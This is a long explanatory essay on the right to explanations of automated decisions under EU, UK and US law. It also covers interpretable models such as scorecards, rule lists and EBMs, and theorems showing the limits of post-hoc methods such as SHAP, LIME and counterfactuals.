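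This is more than the Court of Justice spelled out, and it is closer to what the Austrian expert wanted. Because the resulting explanations are long, the AP recommends layering them, with a short overview of the most relevant data and the person's rights first and further detail for those who click through. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports the AP's example of a bad explanation: "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." In the better version, the applicant learns that the loan amount she requested influenced the refusal most. Following an Amsterdam court ruling, the AP also advises against words like "may" and "possibly", since someone who reads that her income "may have played a role" still does not know whether it did.

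The AP accepts counterfactuals and feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME as aids, but warns that organisations may have to supplement them. It cites a study that found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. Its guidance makes organisations responsible for finding out, before they start using a model, whether any available technique can explain it adequately.

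The draft has no legal force of its own, and the AP's consultation ended in May. The regulator intended to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to a conference programme entry, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Still, the draft gives a good idea of what a cautious bank would write. Here is a letter to the refused applicant that should satisfy both the Court and the AP:

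> We refused your loan because you scored 50 points and we lend only to people who score at least 60. Our computer made this decision without involving a member of staff. It used three facts about you: your income of €32,000, one missed payment and three years in your job. Everyone starts with 20 points. We add one point for every €1,000 of income and two for every year in the job, and deduct eight for every missed payment. With an income of €42,000, or eight years in your job, you would have got the loan. Without the missed payment you would have scored 58, which is still too low. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, tell us your side and challenge the result.

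The letter is also a complete explanation, but only because the formula is so short. The Court objected to complex formulas that come without an explanation, but this formula is simple and the letter explains it. Under the judgment alone, the bank could perhaps have left out the points and told the applicant which three facts counted, how they counted and what would have changed the result. If the formula had hundreds of interacting inputs, the bank would have to decide which elements are essential, and the law gives little guidance on that.

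Specific explanations can reveal more than the organisation might like. The AP mentions a Finnish man whose loan application a system had automatically rejected. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

### The Uber fine

Organisations that ignore these rules risk large fines. On 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it had deactivated drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the investigation, Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The AP classed these as automated decisions because no human took part in them. They affected drivers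 significantly because a blocked driver cannot earn money through the platform.

The Dutch regulator, the AP, found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, according to a statement quoted by Security Affairs in *When the Algorithm Fires You*. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR so far. Uber said that its policies include human reviews, called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

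Much of the case was about whether Uber could automate these decisions at all, so the size of the fine is not a good measure of how strictly regulators judge the content of explanations. The AP had already fined the company €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. Neither fine settles how much a driver should learn about the rating or fraud signal that led Uber to deactivate his account.

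### Decisions that people make with AI

The GDPR rules leave a gap where a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI system. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover such cases. An affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, not the provider, owes this explanation, so a bank cannot refer a loan applicant to the company that supplied the system. Again, the explanation need not list every factor, but it must cover the whole decision, including what the loan officer added.

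The right applies only if the system is on the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

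The Act's right to an explanation would probably cover Harald G., the waiter whom the welfare office put in its lowest group, even if an adviser had confirmed the result. It generally would not cover a patient who wants to know why a diagnostic system found no tumour, because the Act classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk under its product safety rules, not under Annex III. The bank's formula might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act, unlike the GDPR, excludes systems that only follow rules people have written by hand. If a computer had learned the weights from past loans, the bank would find it harder to argue that its formula wasn't AI.

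The AI Act does not define a meaningful explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's definition should apply. This would extend the Dun & Bradstreet standard to decisions in which people take part. BEUC's reading makes sense, since both laws use the word "meaningful" for much the same purpose. However, the GDPR covers the logic of the processing, while Article 86 of the AI Act covers the role of the system, and a court might treat these differently.

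It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. About a week earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, does not list it among the exceptions to the general date. On a literal reading, then, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

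But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists these rules among the provisions the EU postponed, though it doesn't discuss Article 86. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to.

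The amendment also exempts companies from the Act for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption is worded broadly enough to cover Article 86, and for now employers seem to have the stronger argument that it does. If so, a private employer could keep using an old recruitment system for years without owing rejected candidates an explanation under the Act. Anyone who needs an explanation today would be better off relying on the GDPR where it applies.

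### Loans in the EU and the UK

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers borrowers from 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. If a lender's assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

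This duty applies even when automated processing is only part of the decision, so the bank cannot escape it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. The officer's part also belongs in the explanation if it affected the assessment. If the officer had refused the applicant because of something in her file that the formula doesn't use, a letter about her 50 points would mislead her about the decision, even though it described the formula accurately. The requirement to describe "risks" is new compared with the GDPR article. The bank might have to warn, for instance, that its data on missed payments can be out of date.

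Since February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR has allowed solely automated decisions more widely, provided that organisations put safeguards in place. Its new Article 22C requires them to give people information about significant automated decisions, and to let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. The article doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. People in the UK can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. However, British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice made it after the UK had left the EU.

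### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, apply whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. The lender must either state the reasons in its notice of refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not give failure to reach the required score as the only reason, as in "you scored 50 and needed 60".

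For the loan example, this would be enough:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are: income, missed payments, length of employment.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows such short explanations. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of employment" instead of "too short a time in your job". The notice doesn't have to mention weights, the cut-off or what would have changed the result. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. If the missed payment came from a credit bureau's report, another federal law requires the bank to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

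The commentary suggests two ways for a lender to decide which reasons are principal. The first is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For the bank's formula, this is the same calculation as SHAP, so all three factors are equally important, at four points each. The second is to compare her points with those of applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those applicants average €39,000 in income, 0.75 missed payments and four years in their jobs, which gives them 61 points. She is then seven points behind on income and only two on each of the other factors, so income becomes the main reason. The bank may use either method, so two lawful notices could give her different ideas of what to work on.

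Lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when a complex model makes those reasons harder to identify. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too opaque. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for the decision. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The circulars are only guidance. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew them.

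Most other high-risk decisions have no equivalent in federal law. Colorado tried to extend the idea to jobs, housing, health care and other areas with its 2024 AI law. As first passed, the law required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much the AI system contributed to it, and the kinds and sources of data the system used. Legislators postponed the law before these requirements took effect.

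The American notice contains much less than the European letter, but it is harder to get wrong. It reaches people who wouldn't think to ask, it is required whether or not a human was involved in the decision, and a court can quite easily compare a list of three reasons with the model. The European letter is better for someone who wants to know how close she came and what to change. The bank doesn't have to explain in either document why it considers eight points a fair deduction for one missed payment. The Dutch draft comes closest to requiring this, since it calls for organisations to explain what their algorithm is meant to achieve. Under the American commentary, a lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but doesn't have to explain the connection.

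## When is a model simple enough to explain completely?

The bank could send its refused applicant a complete explanation because its formula fits on one line. Researchers have built models almost as short for real decisions, including those about bail and medical treatment. The number of high-risk decisions that could rely on such models depends mainly on how much less accurate they are than more complex ones.

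### Scorecards, rules, trees and curves

A scorecard gives or takes away a few points for each fact about a person and adds them up. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand, but a computer can also work one out from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that predicts whether the police will arrest someone within three years of their release:

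| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets two points and a risk of 73.1%. He can check the sum himself and see that the same record at 25 would have given him a risk of 50%.

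A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits a person decides the output. The complete explanation is that rule, plus the fact that none of the earlier ones applied. In a decision tree, the answer to each test determines the next test, so the explanation is the path a person takes through the tree. Since each person takes only one path, their explanation can be short and complete even when the tree is too big to understand as a whole.

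Additive models are more flexible. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes them as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the prediction, g converts it to a suitable scale, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one fact, such as blood pressure, into a score. A curve can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, whereas a straight line would change the risk by the same amount for every additional year. The best-known additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), usually also has terms for pairs of facts, such as age and blood pressure together, which people can view as contour maps. To explain an output, you read one number off each curve or map. These are the numbers the model added up, unlike the shares that SHAP calculates afterwards.

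### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, not black boxes with explanations attached. She calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age and income. A diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows a smooth trade-off between the two is not based on data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

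There is little reason to use a black box that isn't more accurate than a simpler model. A post-hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, we could use the explanation instead. People also need to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong on a 130-entry form, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

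Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also makes a weaker proposal, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker version seems easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove that no good interpretable model exists, and it would also force organisations to try interpretable models.

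Finding the best short model is often computationally harder than fitting a complicated one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that explicitly aim for small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true for society, but the firm selling the model doesn't bear most of the cost of the model's mistakes, and it may find it hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

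### Three rules against 137 questions

The evidence people cite most often for Rudin's view comes from COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the tool uses 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It uses a secret formula to produce a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 counts as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high.

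Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a transparent model could do as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them would beat the best list so far. When it finishes, it has therefore proved that no other list made from the same conditions does better on the training data. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of who would reoffend within two years:

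1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

On cases held back from training, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The list's errors for black and white defendants were also similar to those of COMPAS, so being readable didn't make it fairer.

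For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants. The participants predicted recidivism correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions matched COMPAS's accuracy.

The comparison with lay people has not held up very well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was largest when participants didn't learn after each case whether they had been right, as judges usually don't. The two-feature model matters more here because it suggests that most of the 137 questions add little to the prediction.

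None of these models predicts reoffending well. A little under half of the defendants in the Florida data reoffended within two years, so someone who always predicted "no" would be right about 55% of the time. The results show that a court gains almost nothing by using COMPAS, a black box, instead of the rules. That is a good reason to prefer the rules, but it doesn't show that either is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

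### The asthma pattern

A readable model can also reveal mistakes that accuracy tests miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the classic case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

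But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent some of these patients home. The mistake would have improved the model's score in tests on more patients from the same records, because those patients had received intensive care too.

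The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with, and it showed the asthma effect as a separate term that doctors could remove. This only works if someone who knows medicine checks the terms.

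### Why there is often a simple model

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a theoretical reason why simple models are so often about as accurate as complex ones. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He also thought accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin argues that both claims are unlikely to be true of the same data.

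Her argument starts with noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and lay-offs that no application form could have recorded. A complicated model fitted to noisy data fits chance patterns in the sample and does worse on new cases, so analysts have to limit its complexity. Many of the models that remain then perform about equally well. If there are enough of them, they will include whole neighbourhoods of similar models. For example, around a wiggly curve that fits well, there are smoother curves that stay close to it everywhere, and if the neighbourhood is large enough, some of them fit about as well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions, but also says that it is generally hard in practice to prove that an interpretable model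 exists for a given problem.

The argument fails if there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can be almost perfect, and simple models may be much less accurate. The argument also fails if the simple models being considered can't approximate the complex ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by interactions among many factors. A good simple model may also exist without anyone finding it. Breiman's tree-building algorithm, CART, chose one split at a time, and Rudin thinks he mistook the weaknesses of that algorithm for weaknesses of decision trees in general.

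### How large is the accuracy gap?

The strongest competition now comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that have already learned from a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They read the past cases in a new table as examples and predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 99 entries on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark at the end of October 2026. The best foundation model had an Elo rating of 1,957. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 1,400, the EBM 1,254 and a linear model 988. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten expected wins for every loss, so the best foundation model should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets, and CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70%.

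But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, published scores for each dataset. For AUC, higher is better, and for the noise data, lower is better:

| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best single type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers getting into serious difficulty (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Diabetes patients returning to hospital (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
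| Customers leaving a bank (AUC) | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Amazon employees' access rights (AUC) | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (error) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 |

The gap is tiny for the borrowers. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who got into difficulty and one who didn't, the best model would put about two more in the right order than the EBM. A model limited to straight lines would put 24 fewer in the right order than the EBM, which uses curves. The gap is large for the aircraft noise data, which follow physical laws and so contain little random variation. It is also large for the access rights, probably because these depend on combinations of role, department and manager.

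These scores are from 2025, and the newest foundation models might widen the gaps somewhat. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that this won't always happen. The study used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, and TabICL, a foundation model from 2025, 0.8440. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405. Removing two variables for things that typically happen only after a diagnosis, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

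Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems because they couldn't. That looks too strong given the TabArena ranking, where foundation models now win almost everywhere. Her practical point still holds for many decisions about people, where the wins are often small. A small gain can still matter, such as when a hospital screens millions of people for a deadly disease. It would be harder for a lender to justify turning away an applicant with a black box for a gain of two pairs in a thousand.

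An organisation has to try several interpretable methods before concluding that a task needs a black box. Billa and colleagues compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and short mathematical formulas usually did best at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no outcomes no method consistently led, and a dataset's characteristics hardly helped to predict which would work best.

### What a complete explanation requires

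A decision can be explained completely if the affected person can get the whole model and a record of any changes staff made to the result, if every input means something on its own, and if there are few enough steps to follow.

Models that use images, free text or speech usually can't be explained completely because of their inputs. A scan, for example, is a grid of numbers, and no single number means anything to a patient. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, argues that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. But "interpretable" means less here than it does for a scorecard. A network might show a doctor which parts of a scan resemble parts of an earlier one, but millions of hidden parameters still determine what counts as a resemblance. A radiologist could instead measure a tumour and enter its diameter into a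 scorecard. The scorecard's calculation would then be open to inspection, but the radiologist's judgement in measuring the tumour would not.

If a neural network measures the tumour, the scorecard has an opaque input. So does a lender's scorecard that awards ten points for a good rating from a credit agency. Every line is readable, but the scorecard doesn't explain the rating. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a method with a subtler form of the same problem. The method changes the last step of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and accuracy on 55 datasets stayed about the same. An applicant could find out which past borrowers counted, and how much, but not why the network treated them as similar to her.

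A model gets harder to understand as it gets longer. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Someone can check a 40-line scorecard with a pen, but will struggle to see how the lines work together. The curves and maps in additive models can also be so jagged that, according to Koike, practitioners cannot check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only simple hills and valleys, each for one pair of facts. With 15 of these, its typical error in predicting Californian house prices was 0.589, compared with 0.462 for an EBM with pairs. On hourly bicycle rentals, its error was 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for one with them. The small gaps between EBMs and black boxes therefore understate how much accuracy can be lost by using a model that a lay person could follow.

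Even a short, fully disclosed model may have weights that lack a good justification. In the heart attack study, the EBM detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. Removing every term involving sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other facts about the patients partly indicated their sex. Further adjustments reduced the gap to about one point. The readable terms helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but they weren't needed to close it. Separate cut-offs for women and men worked just as well, even for a black box.

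Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists only predict and are unsuitable for making policy, because they don't identify causes or account for the relative harms of jailing someone who would not have reoffended and releasing someone who would. Under the Florida rules, a 23-year-old with three prior offences gets a "yes", but a 24-year-old with the same record gets a "no". A 19-year-old man gets a "yes" even with no record, and the complete explanation is his age and sex.

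## Why do explanations of complex models fall short?

A bank with a complex model can't put the whole calculation in a letter, so it will probably run SHAP or another post-hoc method and send the applicant the result. All four methods in the first section produced true statements about the one-line loan formula, and they can do the same for a complex model. But the applicant may learn almost nothing from these statements about the model's decisions for other people, or for her if her circumstances changed.

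### A test for explanations

"You scored 50 because the model gave you 50" is perfectly faithful and completely useless. Günther and colleagues think an explanation should at least tell its recipient something about the model that she couldn't have learned from the output alone. In a paper they revised in November 2026, they turn this idea into a mathematical test with four steps:

1. Start with F, the set of all models the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. She may know that it uses a weighted sum, for example, or a decision tree of some unknown size.
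2. She learns that she scored 50. This leaves F(predict), the models in F that give her a 50.
3. She receives the explanation. This leaves F(explain), the models that give her a 50 and also fit the explanation.
4. Pick a random sample S of n other people. List every pattern of outputs that the models in F(predict) could produce for them, then do the same for F(explain). The explanation is informative if the second list can turn out shorter than the first.

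In symbols, the explanation is informative if

Pr [ F(explain) on S ⊊ F(predict) on S ] > 0

where "on S" means that only the outputs for the people in the sample count, and ⊊ means that the first set of patterns is contained in the second but smaller. A method passes the test for a class of models if its explanations are informative for all large enough samples.

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, and the bank tells her the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes when each input changes slightly. LIME also estimates this, using its own method. For the loan formula, the gradient is 1, −8 and 2. She can combine these weights with her score of 50 to work out that everyone starts with 20 points. Only one model fits what she now knows, so she can calculate anybody's score.

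If all she knows is that the bank uses a decision tree, the gradient is nearly useless. A tree's output changes only when an input crosses a cut-off, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cut-off at exactly €32,000, her own income. But a tree with a cut-off very slightly below that could give everyone in the sample the same outputs as a tree that was ruled out. The explanation therefore eliminates some models but no patterns of outputs, which is why the test counts patterns.

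### Two banks with the same explanation

Imagine a second bank that uses the loan formula with two secret adjustments. It deducts 30 points from people who earn more than €40,000, have no missed payments and have been in their job for more than five years. It adds 30 points for people who earn less than €25,000, have two missed payments and have been in their job for less than two years. The two groups are the same size.

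| | Income (€ thousands) | Missed payments | Years in the job | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 32 | 1 | 3 | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| Person A | 45 | 0 | 6 | 77, gets the loan | 47, refused |
| Person B | 24 | 2 | 1 | 30, refused | 60, gets the loan |

SHAP gives the applicant the same explanation at both banks: −4 for income, −4 for the missed payment and −4 for her years in the job. Her shares depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or imaginary people who have at least one value in common with her. Nobody in the two groups has her income of €32,000, her single missed payment or her three years in the job. The adjustments also cancel out, so the average score stays at 62.

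The gradient and the counterfactuals from the first section are also the same for both banks. An income of €42,000 or eight years in the job would get her a loan from either one. She might reasonably conclude that earning more, paying on time and staying in her job can only help. But at the second bank, she could do all of this, end up with the same profile as Person A and still be refused.

The anchor "income of at most €32,000, at least one missed payment and less than eight years in the job" would reveal the difference between the two banks, because the first bank refuses everyone who fits it, while the second gives a loan to Person B, who also fits it. An anchor that allows 5% of exceptions might hold at both banks, in which case it would not reveal the difference.

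A complex model can learn odd adjustments like these from data without anyone noticing, even though no sensible bank would make them on purpose. The applicant cannot tell from her explanation whether this has happened.

### Results for the four methods

Günther and colleagues proved that this problem affects all the main post-hoc methods when the recipient knows too little about the model:

| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
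|---|---|---|
| Gradients | any smooth function, even one whose slope has a known limit | the slope has a limit and also changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchors | a decision tree of any depth, if the anchor allows exceptions | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the anchor has no exceptions |
| Counterfactuals | a tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a closer counterfactual may exist | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

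The proofs use the same method as the second bank. They take a model that fits the explanation and change its outputs for other people without changing the explanation.

A tiny change to a model can make its gradients misleading. Suppose the bank's model follows the loan formula, but with 0.01 × sin(1000 × (income − 32)) subtracted. This adds a ripple that changes any score by at most a hundredth of a point, but the ripple is so narrow that its slope can be steep. At €32,000, the gradient for income becomes −9 instead of 1, so the explanation suggests that a pay rise would hurt the applicant a lot. LIME would smooth out this particular ripple because it uses a wider neighbourhood, but it doesn't capture what the model does outside that neighbourhood.

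The result for SHAP holds even for additive models, if their curves can be trees of any depth. This is surprising because SHAP recovers exactly how much each input added to an additive model's score. But knowing that an income of €32,000 contributed −4 doesn't tell an applicant what €33,000 would contribute if the curve can jump anywhere. She would have to see the whole curve, which the designers of an Explainable Boosting Machine can show her.

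SHAP also has a problem with correlated inputs. To calculate the shares, it combines one person's values with other people's, so it may run the model on a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The model's output for such people can be arbitrary, since nobody like that ever applies, but it still affects the explanation. Günther and colleagues give an extreme example in which two inputs are always equal. SHAP then becomes uninformative even for a class of simple models on which it otherwise passes the test.

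A counterfactual is much more useful if it is the closest one, because everyone who differs less from the applicant than it does must then get the same result as her. In practice, software searches for a nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the closest. Such a counterfactual becomes informative if the applicant also learns its score and a limit on how fast the score can change. For example, suppose the bank tells her that she would score 63 with an income of €45,000, and that a €1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than one point. She can then be sure that any income from €42,000 to €48,000 would be enough if nothing else changed.

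If one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative, provided that their anchors don't overlap. For example, an applicant who asked a thousand friends for their scores and SHAP values would learn something from the scores but nothing more from the SHAP values.

### What the theorems leave open

These results hold even if the bank is honest and calculates every explanation exactly. But they don't make the explanations false. SHAP never gives a share to an input the model doesn't use, so a share of −4 for missed payments means that the model uses them somewhere. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the bank considered a certain fact.

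The theorems also consider only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. Models like the second bank's may be rare. If they are, an explanation could make some patterns of outputs much less likely without excluding any, and it would still fail the test. Günther and colleagues want to extend their framework to arguments from probability. Until someone does, it is hard to say how badly explanations mislead people about the models that banks and hospitals use. The proofs also cover only tables of facts, not text or images.

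Even an explanation proven to be informative may be no use to anyone, because informativeness is a minimum requirement. An explanation passes the test if it rules out anything at all, and the test doesn't identify what that is. A decision tree with three levels of questions has at most eight outputs, so an explanation can narrow down its behaviour considerably. With 20 levels, it can have more than a million outputs, and the proof for SHAP finds a missing pattern only in a sample larger than that.

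### Can SHAP show which way to go?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined more specific uses of explanations, such as finding out whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score, or whether her income affects the score at all. People often answer these questions from a SHAP chart, assuming that a positive share means a higher value would raise the score and a share of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

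The theorem covers every feature attribution method with two properties. The shares the method assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output, and in an additive model, each input must get the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

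The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the person's value and the comparison group includes people outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the model could be flexible enough to behave in any way near the person and to follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second assumption, but the bank's formula doesn't.

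Suppose someone uses the SHAP value for income to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a fall, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rise, both for the model that is hardest to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, so no rule for reading SHAP values can guarantee better results than flipping a coin.

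The reason is easiest to see in a model with only one input, such as income. A person's SHAP value is then their score minus the average score. Changing the scores of people with very different incomes moves the average, so it can produce any SHAP value for this person, regardless of how the score rises or falls near their income. SHAP values can also mislead outside such worst cases. In one calculation with a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of the SHAP value was wrong for at least a quarter of the models.

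Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict how each network would react to changes in an input, then made the changes to check the predictions. Both methods were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would work.

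In theory, gradients can answer questions about small enough changes. This is consistent with the finding that they are uninformative, because the applicant doesn't know how small the change has to be. For the bank's score with the ripple, it would have to be a couple of euros.

Trying a change is a better way to find out how a model reacts to it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's slope has a known limit, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test would have more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A bank can easily run it, but an applicant who can't query the model has no way to do so.

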